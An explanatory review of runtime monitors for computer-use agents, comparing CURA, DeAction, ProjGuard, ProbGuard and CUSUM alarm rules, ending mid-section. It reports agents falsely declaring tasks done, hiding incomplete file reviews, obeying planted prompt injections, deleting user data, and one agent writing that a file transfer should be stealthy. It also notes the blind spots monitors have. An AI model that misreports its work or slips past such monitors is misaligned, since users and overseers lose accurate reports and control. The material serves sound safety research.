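# Runtime monitors for computer-use agents: alarms, false alarms and certified guarantees

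## What is a runtime monitor, and why not rely on the agent's own report?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer or phone through its screen, mouse, keyboard and commands. It carries out a user's typed request in the same programs a person would use. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes one commercial agent, whose model looks at the screen and uses a cursor and keyboard as a person does. Such an agent can send an email or delete a file, and some of its actions are hard to undo.

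A runtime monitor is a separate system that checks the agent's work during a task and can raise an alarm when the work looks unsafe or likely to fail. Developers already ship products with some version of this. OpenAI, for example, lists "active monitoring systems" among Operator's safeguards, along with prompts that ask the user to confirm critical actions. A simpler alternative is to let the agent finish and then read its own report. Several research groups have measured how reliable such reports are.

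### One task from start to finish

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, describe how the agent they monitored handled an ordinary office task. (CURA, the name of their monitor, is short for Certified Runtime Alarms for Computer-Use Agents.) The user asked the agent to brighten an overly dark picture on slide two of a presentation, then save the picture to the desktop under a specified file name. One language model, qwen3.7-plus, filled all three roles in the agent's pipeline. A feasibility gate first inspected the machine to judge whether the task was possible. A planner then wrote four milestones. An executor looked at screenshots and acted on them until it declared the task done.

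A step is one action by the agent, together with what the agent sees and writes around that action. At each step, the surrounding software, called the harness, took a screenshot, asked the agent for one action, executed it on a virtual machine and added a line to a log. The agent could also read files or run short scripts within a step, since only an action that needed the mouse or keyboard ended it. The slide task took 17 steps but 50 calls to the language model, of which the gate made 20. The whole sequence of steps is called the trajectory, or run.

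Before declaring the task complete, the executor ran code to check whether the image had become brighter. The benchmark's checker then pulled the saved file from the machine, confirmed that it was brighter and still recognisably the same picture, and gave full marks. But the run had problems that the score did not reflect. The gate had used up its allowance of calls without reaching a verdict and had defaulted to "feasible", two approaches had failed, and the pipeline had changed something on the machine without logging it.

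A monitor runs alongside the agent. CURA reads each new screenshot along with the executor's written reasoning, its action and a few measurements such as timing, and uses them to update a running total of risk. It raises an alarm when that total crosses a threshold fixed in advance. It does not alter the agent or its instructions.

### Counting alarms

Kumar and colleagues tested their monitor on OSWorld-Verified, a 2025 version of a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, which XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced. The original *OSWorld* has 369 tasks, or 361 without the eight that depend on Google Drive; Kumar and colleagues used 361, having dropped eight that needed a login they did not hold. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. Setting those outcomes against CURA's alarms at one threshold gives four groups of runs:

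| | Run failed | Run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 30 (correct alarms) | 19 (false alarms) |
| **No alarm** | 41 (misses) | 271 (correctly left alone) |

The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases on which the monitor raises an alarm, here 19 of 290, or 6.6%. Recall is the share of bad cases on which it raises one, here 30 of 71, or 42%. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, here 30 of 49, or 61%. The other alarms, roughly four in ten, fell on runs that went on to succeed. Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on runs they had not used to fit the monitor or set its threshold, and got similar results, with an average false-alarm rate of 5.6% and recall of 41%.

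An operator who deploys a monitor has to decide what share of successful runs it may interrupt with a false alarm. This limit is the false-alarm budget, written α. The table uses α = 0.10, so at most one successful run in ten should trigger an alarm. A tighter budget lowers recall. CURA caught 28% of the failures at α = 0.05 and 61% at α = 0.20.

All of these rates change when the threshold moves. AUROC describes how well the underlying score ranks cases, whatever the threshold:

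AUROC = P(score of a random bad case > score of a random good case),

with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In this data there are 71 × 290 = 20,590 ways to pair a failure with a success. CURA's score for finished runs had an AUROC of 0.828, which means that it put the failure above the success in about 17,000 of those pairs. That score had the benefit of the complete run. An alarm has to go off while the agent is still working, which is one reason why a respectable AUROC can sit beside a recall of 42%.

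### Unsafe actions and failed tasks

A "bad" case in the table above is a task failure, meaning the run did not achieve what the user asked. A monitor can also look for unsafe actions, which cause or risk harm the user did not ask for. Task failures and unsafe actions can each occur without the other.

In the slide task, the agent could have brightened the image and saved it under the right name, but deleted a folder of the user's photographs along the way to free up disk space. The checker inspects only the saved picture, so the run would still earn full marks. If the agent had instead saved the image without brightening it and touched nothing else, it would have failed the task, but the user would have lost only some time and no data.

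*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for computer-use agents, has a name for the deleted-folder case, "unsafe completion", and builds tests around it: the request is harmless, and a plausible-looking action would advance it while breaking a constraint that a careful agent would respect. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) expresses the same separation as a product, which it uses to train agents:

r = r_c × r_s

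Here r_c lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the final state satisfies the request. The safety term r_s is 1 if no step triggered an event on the forbidden list, and 0 otherwise. The run with the deleted folder scores 1 × 0 and the run with the dim image scores 0 × 1. Both products are zero, which is what a trainer wants, but anyone evaluating a monitor needs to see the two factors separately.

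Papers differ on whether accidents count as unsafe behaviour. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) instructs its automated judge to assess success and safety separately, and to count accidents as safety violations, including a mistakenly deleted file or an email to the wrong address. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) limits "unsafe unintended behaviour" to goal-directed action towards a harmful outcome, which excludes ordinary execution errors such as clicking in the wrong place. A stray click on "Delete" could therefore count as unsafe under the first definition but not the second, which would change a monitor's measured recall.

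Other benchmarks count some side effects as task failures. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a list of changes the agent must make and a list of things it must leave alone. One task asks the agent to mark five unread invoice emails as read. An agent fails if it also marks an unrelated message, even though it did everything the user wanted. Such overreach made up 18% of the failures the researchers classified among agents that read web pages as text.

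It is hard to say how often runs marked as successes were unsafe. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27–78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had marked as successes. That range probably overstates the share of unsafe completions, because skipping a required policy check does not always hurt anyone.

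CURA, the certified alarm studied most directly on desktop agents, is designed to detect task failure. Kumar and colleagues label a run as failed when its benchmark score falls below 0.99, and they state that their certificate, which bounds false alarms, provides no guarantee about safety. CURA's recall of 42% is the share of failed runs it flagged. The run with the deleted photographs would count as a success in their data, so an alarm on it would count as a false alarm.

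### What the agent's own report is worth

The agent in the CURA study had a mean score of 82.9 on the 361 tasks, above the human reference of 72.4. The executor declared success in 64 of the agent's 71 failures. Six others reached the 100-step limit, and the model provider's content filter cut off the last. The executor never declared failure in these runs, although it had a function for doing so and could have used it in any of about 9,100 model calls. In 61 of the 64 false claims, it mentioned no obstacle. Kumar and colleagues found no sign of strategic deception, and in some runs the written reasoning recorded the trouble as it happened. One executor wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible" and later declared the task done.

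The agent's completion claims were right in 267 of 331 cases, or 80.7%. Since 80.3% of all runs succeeded, a user learned almost nothing from a claim of success. The length of the run was more informative. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, but claims made after fifty steps were right only 41% of the time.

The agent may stay silent about failure partly because its instructions, which Kumar and colleagues print in their supplement, contradict each other. One passage tells the executor that it must call the failure function as soon as it thinks a task is infeasible. A later passage reserves that function for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and tells the executor not to second-guess the gate's verdict on feasibility. The gate wrongly passed seven impossible tasks, and the executor falsely claimed success on all seven. In four of them, it had correctly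 worked out that the task was impossible but then deferred to the gate.

It is difficult to say how much this explains. Those seven tasks account for about a ninth of the false claims, but the later passage also left an executor that was stuck on a possible task with no approved way to give up. It still did not have to claim success. The instructions were to declare completion only after finishing every milestone, and it could have kept working until the budget ran out. The absence of declared failures is therefore rather weak evidence about the model, and the 64 false claims are better evidence. Rerunning the failures without the later passage would help to separate the two explanations.

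Kumar and colleagues also ran a much weaker agent, the open-weight UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same 361 tasks. It solved 113 and declared failure 142 times, but only 44.9% of its 214 completion claims were right. The researchers conclude that greater capability had removed the agent's willingness to report trouble. That seems too strong, because the two systems differ in design as well as ability. The 214 completion claims and the 147 runs that hit the step limit already add up to 361, so the declared failures probably came from runs that hit the limit anyway. If so, they gave an operator little information beyond the step count.

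Agents outside this pipeline also make false claims of completion. *VLAA-GUI*, a project that builds desktop agents, identifies premature declarations of success as one of two behaviours behind most failures on its benchmark. Some agents, for instance, stop after only opening a "Save As" dialog. Yin and colleagues tested six browser agents on websites altered in ways a competent user could work around. Of the runs that an agent declared finished, between 54% and 85% had failed, depending on the agent. In one, the agent submitted a shopping return, received a forged success response and declared the task finished at the fifth step without checking the order's status. The researchers designed these sites to provoke errors, so the percentages don't indicate how often agents fail in ordinary use, but they do show how readily agents accept a success message without checking it.

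On benchmarks without that kind of sabotage, Advani counted how often failed runs ended with a claim of success. In simulated customer service, the share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but 3% for telecom. The telecom tasks differ by letting a simulated user check the state of the system independently. This may explain the gap, but Advani cautions that more environments of this type are needed to establish the cause. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, the share was 75.8% among failed runs that recorded an explicit verdict, though the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o.

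Newer models are not clearly better at reporting accurately on long, dull work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents built on twelve recent models to review collections of files, then checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed full coverage or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. These agents work mainly through commands instead of a screen, so the result applies to desktop work only by analogy.

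Users often cannot tell whether a task was done either. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users reviewed 800 failed attempts to carry out an action on a website. They judged 56% of them done when going by the agent's report, and still judged 27% done after checking the state of the site. Making this check at the end of every run would be a sensible precaution with or without a monitor.

Even a perfectly honest final report would come too late for some purposes, such as stopping an email to the wrong address, because it arrives after the last action. Inspecting the final state has the same problem. A runtime monitor can raise an alarm during the run. On the failed runs that CURA caught at the 10% budget, the alarm came a median of 31 steps before the end. This interval is called the lead time.

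## What can a monitor watch?

An alarm during a run has to rest on evidence that exists before the run ends. Monitors differ in which parts of the run they read and how they turn them into a score. Some compute statistics from the agent's behaviour, some ask a second language model for a judgement, and some learn from past runs which situations lead to trouble. (A few read the agent model's internal activations, or the operating system's log of program calls.)

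### Behavioural records

CURA computes statistics from four families of signals, all drawn from data that the harness already logs. It does not try to judge whether an action is sensible.

The simplest is effort, measured by how many tokens (chunks of text) the executor wrote and how many mouse and keyboard actions it took. Failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so even these counts are informative.

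Another family of signals is wording that suggests a change of plan. Before running any monitoring experiments, Kumar and colleagues settled on sixteen text patterns, such as "different approach", "not working" and "going in circles". At least one appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Part of this gap arises because failed runs are longer, but they also had more matching statements per ten calls to the executor (3.47, against 1.06). The family also includes how often the agent announces a new approach while repeating one of its last three actions, and how often it presses Escape.

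The third family compares each step with steps from successful runs, using four measurements: how much the screen changed, how long the step took, how many tokens the executor wrote and how long its reasoning was. Typing a paragraph and clicking a button have different normal values, so CURA learns a separate mean and standard deviation for each type of action. The deviation score is

NLL_t = ½ Σ_d ((v_t,d − μ_c,d) / σ_c,d)² + Σ_d log σ_c,d

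Here v_t,d is measurement d at step t, after rescaling, and c is the type of action. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that measurement over successful steps of the same type, so the bracketed fraction is the number of standard deviations between the measurement and its mean. A click that takes three standard deviations longer than usual adds ½ × 3² = 4.5 to the score, whereas four measurements that are each off by one standard deviation add only 2 in total. Because the deviations are squared, an unusually fast step raises the score as much as an equally unusual slow one. The second sum depends only on the type of action, and is larger for types whose measurements vary widely. Apart from a constant, the score is the negative logarithm of a normal (Gaussian) distribution that treats the four measurements as independent.

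The last family measures surprise at the next screen. An image encoder turns each screenshot into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers arranged so that similar images get similar lists. A linear model, fitted only on successful runs, then predicts the next embedding from the current one and a few measurements such as the step number. The surprise is

r_t = 1 − ⟨ê_t+1 / ‖ê_t+1‖, e_t+1⟩

where ê is the predicted embedding and e the actual one. The angle brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and the results added. Both lists have length one after the division, so this product is the cosine of the angle between them. The surprise is 0 when prediction and reality point the same way, and 1 when they are at right angles. But the predictor does not know which action the agent took. An error message might raise the score, and so might a correct visit to a rarely used menu.

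To score a finished run, CURA combines eight signals from these families with logistic regression, which gives each signal a weight and produces a probability of failure. Kumar and colleagues added the families one at a time and measured how well the result ranked tasks that they had left out when fitting the weights:

| Signals included | AUROC | p-value of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.794 | – |
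| + wording | 0.797 | 0.445 |
| + deviation from successful steps | 0.803 | 0.116 |
| + surprise at the next screen | 0.828 | 0.043 |

Only the last gain is statistically significant, and only marginally, because its p-value is one-sided and the smallest of three. The total token count alone reached 0.802, and CURA's advantage of 0.026 over it was not significant (p = 0.101). In a stricter test, the researchers refitted the models of normal behaviour and reselected the signals within each round of testing, and the result was 0.802, the same as the token count.

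The study included only 71 failures, so it may have been too small to detect a modest advantage. Still, on these results, an operator who already counts tokens has little reason to expect CURA to rank finished runs better. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and base their case for CURA on live alarms instead. They also report a score of 0.808 for a version that leaves out the run's token and step totals. That version could be useful where some tasks are long for good reasons.

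Some of the risk was detectable before the agent acted. Records from the feasibility gate alone gave an AUROC of 0.688, which rose to 0.736 with the planner's records and 0.809 by the fifteenth step. At the gate, the number of tokens written predicted risk as well as the combined score did, with longer deliberation over whether a task was possible indicating higher risk.

Several more sophisticated signals failed. A language model that judged whether a single screenshot violated expectations scored 0.497, which is no better than chance. The probabilities that the agent's model assigned to its own words added nothing beyond the effect of length. Adding embeddings of the agent's reasoning to a baseline lowered its score from 0.748 to 0.738. A version of CURA with fourteen signals scored 0.811, significantly worse than the version with eight. No behavioural signal reliably separated the failures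 that a better plan would fix from those it would not, so CURA can indicate that a run is going wrong but gives little indication of why.

The benefit of combining signals also did not carry over to the weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B agent. Individual signals still worked, with an AUROC of 0.818 for token count and 0.696 for next-screen surprise. But adding the deviation and surprise signals to effort lowered the AUROC from 0.784 to 0.768. This agent succeeded only 113 times, which left fewer examples of normal behaviour to learn from. It also tended to fail by revisiting screens and repeating actions, whereas the stronger agent's failures looked tidy but took a lot of work. Anyone monitoring a new agent will therefore probably need to choose and fit the signals again.

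A simple detector for repeated actions would not solve this. Kumar and colleagues tried one on 15 long runs they had reviewed by hand, and it agreed with their judgment on 12. It mistook legitimate repetition, such as formatting table cells one by one, for a loop. It also missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches without repeating any sequence exactly.

### Language-model judges

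CURA's signals don't depend on what the user asked for. A language model can compare the user's request with the action the agent is about to take. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind, DeAction, which checks every action before the agent executes it and needs no access to the agent's reasoning or internal parameters.

DeAction starts with a quick check. A language model receives the request, a summary of the run so far, the current screenshot and the proposed action. It decides whether the action is clearly a necessary or standard step towards the goal, and gives a one-sentence reason. Opening the mail program when the task is to send an email would pass. If there is any doubt, the model does a fuller analysis in four parts:

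1. It looks for malicious instructions on the screen.
2. It works out what the action does, since a click may arrive only as a pair of coordinates.
3. It predicts the consequences, including any that would not show up immediately.
4. It judges whether the action and its consequences fit the request.

After each executed action, DeAction writes a summary, about a sentence long, of what the agent did and what changed. Each summary takes about 41 tokens, compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot. In tests on a subset of the benchmark, using summaries instead of a history of screenshots improved detection and cut the time per step from 18 seconds to 11.

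Ning and colleagues call an action "misaligned" if it cannot be justified as part of a legitimate attempt at the task, and they distinguish three kinds. An agent may follow malicious instructions planted in a web page, pop-up or document (prompt injection). It may cause harm without any attacker, for example by extracting the subtitles from a user's video and then deleting the video to tidy up. It may also do something harmless but irrelevant, such as opening an unrelated program, so misalignment covers more than unsafe actions. It also differs from task failure, because clumsy or unsuccessful actions still count as aligned if they are a genuine attempt to help.

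The researchers built MisActBench, a benchmark of 2,264 steps from 558 runs. Three people labelled each step and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.84). Of the 1,000 misaligned steps, 562 followed malicious instructions, 210 caused unintended harm and 228 were irrelevant. The steps that followed malicious instructions came from runs in which an attack had succeeded. Accidents were too rare to collect this way, so the researchers staged them. A language model chose one of 13 templates, such as deleting a file, and a plausible moment for it. The researchers then inserted the harmful actions into an otherwise normal run and replayed it. These staged accidents may differ from real ones, which often grow out of an earlier misunderstanding.

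The results below include Task Shield and InferAct, two older methods that Ning and colleagues adapted for comparison. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the reported precision and recall and the number of steps of each type.

| Monitor and underlying model | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 89.9% | 76.8% | about 7% |
| DeAction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2% | 74.0% | about 8% |
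| DeAction, GPT-5.1 Instant | 73.4% | 86.4% | about 25% |
| Task Shield, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5% | 75.8% | about 41% |
| InferAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4% | 96.0% | about 81% |

InferAct had a recall of 96%, but it also flagged four-fifths of the acceptable steps. DeAction did much better, though its false-alarm rate more than tripled when the underlying model changed from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.1 Instant. It was best at recognising actions that followed malicious instructions, and was worse at recognising the two kinds of action that arise without an attacker.

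The quick check saves some time but is not good enough alone. On the same subset, it took 4.2 seconds per step and had a precision of 70.6%. The fuller analysis alone took 13.1 seconds, and the two together took 11.3 seconds with a precision of 85.4%. Ning and colleagues suggest that the saving could be larger in real use, where most actions are routine. In their live tests, the quick check approved 45% of actions, in 3.2 seconds on average. DeAction took 7.2 of the average step's 28.1 seconds.

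Ning and colleagues ran the live tests with GPT-5.1 Instant and three agents. On tasks with planted instructions, attacks on an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time without DeAction and 6% with it. The rate fell from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's agent and from 32% to 2% for the open-source OpenCUA-72B. Success rates on ordinary OSWorld tasks changed by −2.2 to +4.7 percentage points. DeAction also explains each objection to the agent and asks for a better action, up to three times, so these figures don't measure detection alone.

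DeAction's mistakes included missing well-disguised instructions, misreading what a click at given coordinates would do, and defining task relevance too narrowly. The last may come partly from its prompts, which treat any interaction with an advertising pop-up as a deviation, even closing it. Under this rule, an agent that closed an advert covering the page it needed would trigger a false alarm.

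These results are compatible with the chance-level score of the judge in the CURA study, because the two models were given different inputs and tasks. The CURA judge had to predict from one screenshot whether the whole task would fail, whereas DeAction's model receives the request, the history and the action, and assesses only the next step.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a different threat, a user who asks for something harmful. Its benchmark, CUAHarm, includes 52 computer tasks such as disabling a firewall or adding a hidden user with full privileges. Agents built on nine models attempted these tasks through a command terminal, and four models served in turn as the monitor. A run counted as detected if the monitor flagged it at any point.

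On average, the monitors detected 77% of the runs. Because all of the tasks were malicious, this figure is recall, though Tian and colleagues call it accuracy. It doesn't measure false alarms, and a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 100%. The same monitors did better on 52 simpler requests, such as generating fake news, where detection ranged from 83% to 100% depending on the pairing of agent and monitor. Such a request usually produces one self-contained answer, whereas the harm in a computer task may be spread over several commands that each look ordinary.

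Tian and colleagues also tested whether monitors do better when they can read the agent's reasoning. Average recall over all 36 pairings was 77% with the reasoning and 65% with only the agent's actions. In one case, an agent copied a user's pictures into an upload folder. The commands looked like a backup, but the agent had written in its reasoning that the transfer should be stealthy. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as when an agent overheated a processor to force a shutdown. The monitor that read the agent's reasoning classified the episode as a legitimate stress test, while the monitor that saw only the commands flagged it.

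The 12-point drop probably overstates how much the reasoning helps the monitor. When the monitor could read the reasoning, it could also read the user's instruction, which often stated the harmful purpose outright. The two conditions also covered different tasks, because the actions-only test left out every task that the agent had refused immediately. Three agents (two Gemini models and Mistral Large 2) refused almost nothing, so their task sets were nearly the same in both conditions. For these agents, average recall fell only from about 74% to 72%. A fair test would score the same runs in both conditions and show the monitor the instruction each time.

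Summarising the run gave a further improvement of up to 13%. The monitor first summarises individual interactions, then combines the summaries into a report on the whole run and bases its decision on that report. The gain was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Together with DeAction's results, this suggests that current models judge a long run better from a condensed account than from the raw record.

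### Learned models of behaviour

Calling a language model at every step is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to learn from past runs what trouble looks like, then compare each new run against that. *ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) did this to detect prompt injection, using only the agent's written responses.

At each step, ProjGuard collects everything the agent has written so far and counts the words. A hash function, which assigns each word to a fixed slot, compresses these counts into a list of 2,048 numbers, v_t. ProjGuard then reduces the list to a single number, z_t = w · v_t, by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up the results. It chooses the weights w by linear discriminant analysis, which maximises

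(w · (m₁ − m₀))² / (wᵀ(S₀ + S₁)w)

where m₀ and m₁ are the average lists for safe and unsafe runs, and S₀ and S₁ describe the spread within each group. The best weights push the two averages far apart while keeping each group tightly bunched. The risk score compares the distances from the new run to the two group centres, c₀ for safe and c₁ for unsafe:

ρ_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−(|z_t − c₀| − |z_t − c₁|)))

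A run halfway between the centres scores 0.5. ProjGuard raises an alarm above 0.6, so a run must be about 0.41 units closer to the unsafe centre than to the other one to trigger it. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

After an alarm, a second model that can read screenshots proposes the next action. On variants of tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop safety tests, using GPT-5.4 as the second model reduced the share of unsafe runs from 16% to 3% and raised task completion from 59% to 65%. The share of unsafe runs depends heavily on the second model, and was 12% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. When Contreras and colleagues kept GPT-5.4 but replaced ProjGuard's word-based score with OpenJev, a 27-billion-parameter decision model, 4% of runs were unsafe and task completion was 58%.

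It is less clear how well ProjGuard itself detects attacks, because the researchers did not measure its false-alarm rate. They fitted it on 196 runs, of which only 14 were unsafe. With 2,048 numbers per run, some set of weights will almost always separate so few examples perfectly, so ProjGuard has to be judged on new runs. The 784 test runs were new, but they were variants of the same 50 base tasks, so ProjGuard may have learned the vocabulary of these particular attacks, a possibility that Contreras and colleagues acknowledge. They also applied it without refitting to 50 tasks from another benchmark, RiosWorld, and found 4% of runs unsafe. But they did not report the rate without ProjGuard for those tasks, so it is hard to say how much it helped.

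The token counts are also puzzling. Contreras and colleagues report about 300 tokens per task, which is meant to include the agent's own calls and everything it reads, but a single reduced screenshot in the CURA pipeline takes about 900. ProjGuard surely uses fewer tokens than a judge that runs at every step, but the size of the reported reduction needs checking.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) models the situation around the agent instead of the agent's words. An expert lists yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might include whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and ProbGuard counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and 31 of those times the next state had the stove on, which gives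 a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard also adds a small constant to the count for every move the expert considers possible, so that a possible move missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. From it, ProbGuard can calculate the probability h(s) that a run now in state s will never reach an unsafe state. For an unsafe state, h is 0, and for a safe finish it is 1. For any other state,

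h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) h(s′)

which averages the safety of the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a desktop agent has selected a folder that it should not delete. In past runs, the next step from this state led to a safe finish 60% of the time, left the folder selected 30% of the time and deleted it 10% of the time. If h is the chance of staying safe from this state, then h = 0.6 + 0.3h, so h is about 0.86. If the operator requires h to be at least 0.9, the monitor raises an alarm while the folder still exists.

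Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated driving and household tasks, not on desktop agents. In driving, its longest warning before a violation was 15.84 seconds at a threshold that produced no false alarms, and 38.66 seconds at stricter ones. In household tasks, prompting the agent again after an alarm reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its original level. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. The monitor added less than 50 milliseconds of delay in the household tests and about 100 milliseconds in driving.

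Applying this to a desktop would be harder. A car has a position and a speed, and the traffic rules are known in advance. On a desktop, someone would have to decide which facts about a user's files, accounts and messages matter, and find a way to read them during the run. Because the model uses only the current state, those facts would also have to include any relevant history, such as whether the agent had already made a backup.

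### Costs, access and blind spots

| Monitor | What it reads | What it needs beforehand | Added cost per step | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURA | Screenshots, reasoning, actions, timing | Past runs of the same agent, mostly successful | One pass through an image encoder | Quick failures and mistaken plans |
| DeAction | Request, screenshot, proposed action, summaries | A capable language model | 7.2 seconds on average | Disguised instructions and misread clicks |
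| ProjGuard | The agent's written responses | Runs labelled safe or unsafe | Under a millisecond, before any intervention | Harm that leaves little trace in the agent's wording |
| ProbGuard | Expert-chosen facts about the situation | Past runs and a definition of "unsafe" | Roughly 50–100 milliseconds | Harm outside the chosen facts |

CURA requires only modest access, but that includes the agent's written reasoning. If a model provider hides that text, an operator loses the wording signals and one of the four measurements used to detect deviation. DeAction and ProbGuard don't need the reasoning. DeAction can also monitor a new agent without any past runs, which may justify its higher running cost where the agent or its tasks change often. In DeAction's evaluation, using lighter models for the quick check and the summaries cut the cost by 65% with similar detection, but using a weaker model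 for the fuller analysis made detection noticeably worse.

CURA was best at catching failures that lasted a long time. At the 10% false-alarm budget, it caught 61% of failures in tasks that spanned several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. In the missed runs, the agent typically finished quickly and claimed success confidently but wrongly. In one document-editing case, the agent carried out its plan without difficulty, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about style and would have scored 0.29. With the right content, the same executor scored 0.99. Nothing in the behaviour distinguished the two runs, so a monitor would have had to examine the plan.

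CURA would struggle with the deleted photographs from the slide task for the same reason, since a single delete command can look like any other quick, successful step. DeAction would have a good chance of catching the deletion if its model correctly identified what the command would remove. ProjGuard might respond if the agent wrote about the deletion in words that resembled ProjGuard's unsafe examples. ProbGuard would raise an alarm only if someone had included the user's photographs among the facts it tracks.

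## How do step-by-step scores become an alarm?

Most of the monitors described so far produce a number at each step. To interrupt a run, a monitor also needs a rule for turning those numbers into a decision. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) writes such a rule in general form as

τ = min{t ≥ 1 : W_t > b}

Here W_t is a quantity calculated from everything the monitor has seen up to step t, b is the threshold, and τ is the step at which the alarm goes off. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms, but the monitor also misses more bad runs and catches the others later. Depending on the monitor, W_t can be the latest score, a running total of evidence, or a ratio that compares how well the scores fit bad runs with how well they fit good ones.

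### A threshold on each score

The simplest rule raises an alarm at the first score past a threshold. ProjGuard does this with a threshold of 0.6, and DeAction does much the same, since its model passes or rejects each action separately.

Under this rule, only the highest score in a run matters. With a threshold of 2, a run with one score of 2.1 and nineteen scores of zero triggers an alarm, whereas a run with twenty scores of 1.9 does not. The rule is reasonable if a single step can do serious damage, but it works badly for catching an agent that tries one menu after another without getting anywhere, because no single step looks very strange.

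### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and it became a standard tool of quality control. The total starts at zero and changes at each step according to

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − k)

where S_t is the score of the current step and k is a fixed allowance, subtracted every time. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

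Suppose k = 0.5 and the threshold is 3.5. Run A has four mildly suspicious steps in a row. Run B has a single step that is more suspicious than those, followed by normal steps.

| Step | Run A: score | Run A: total | Run B: score | Run B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.6 (alarm) | 0 | 0.2 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on run A but not on run B. A single-score threshold of 2 would do the reverse. Neither method is right in general. In run A, the agent might be repeating steps without making progress, or it might be doing a task that really is fiddly. The score of 2.2 in run B might come from a slow-loading window or from the agent deleting the user's photos.

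The allowance k makes the total drift down during normal steps. A common choice is the midpoint between the average score on normal steps and the average score on bad ones, so k = 0.5 suits a score that averages 0 on normal steps and 1 on bad ones. The floor at zero stops earlier normal steps from delaying an alarm. Without it, ten steps with a score of 0 would take the total to −5, and it would then have to rise by 8.5 instead of 3.5 to reach the threshold.

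CURA also uses k = 0.5. Its step score is the sum of six signals, each measured in standard deviations from its normal value. Four are live versions of signals from the previous section. The other two measure how widely the agent's visits are spread over the screens it has seen and how new the current screen is. Kumar and colleagues subtract the newness signal because a run that stops reaching new screens is more likely to be stuck.

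CURA's thresholds are 42.70, 16.97 and 5.47 for false-alarm budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%. A run needs an average score of about 2.2 to reach 16.97 within ten steps, because 10 × (2.2 − 0.5) = 17. If the total is zero, a single step must score at least about 17.5 to trigger the alarm. This helps explain why CURA misses failures that end quickly.

It also matters whether a monitor combines its signals before or after accumulating them. CURA adds up its six signals before running one CUSUM. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor for tool-using agents that runs a separate CUSUM for each of three channels (the agent's text, the uncertainty of its tokens, and its actions) and bases its alarm on the largest total, because averaging the channels can hide a problem in only one of them. In Dubey's tests, taking the largest total contributed more to detection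 than the type of predictive model used to produce the scores.

The CUSUM monitor needs time to accumulate scores. Dubey compared it with a monitor that scores each step separately by its distance from normal behaviour, using 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures. The CUSUM monitor detected 9 percentage points more of the failures when three or fewer steps remained after the trouble began, 14 points more with four to eight steps remaining, and 40 points more with nine or more. Some of this advantage may come from the CUSUM monitor's predictive model, which also retains information from earlier steps.

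Many failures do not leave that much time. Dubey also ran both monitors on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group. Of its 771 failures, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and neither monitor caught any of these. Only 7% lasted nine or more steps after it, and of these the CUSUM monitor caught 51% and the memoryless one 17%. Over the whole collection, the CUSUM monitor caught 4.8% of failures at a false-alarm budget of 5%, although its AUROC was a respectable 0.745.

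Failed desktop runs may leave more room for an alarm. Their median length in the CURA study was 23 steps, but the study did not mark where each failure began, so it is unclear how many of those steps came after the decisive mistake.

### Comparing bad runs with good ones

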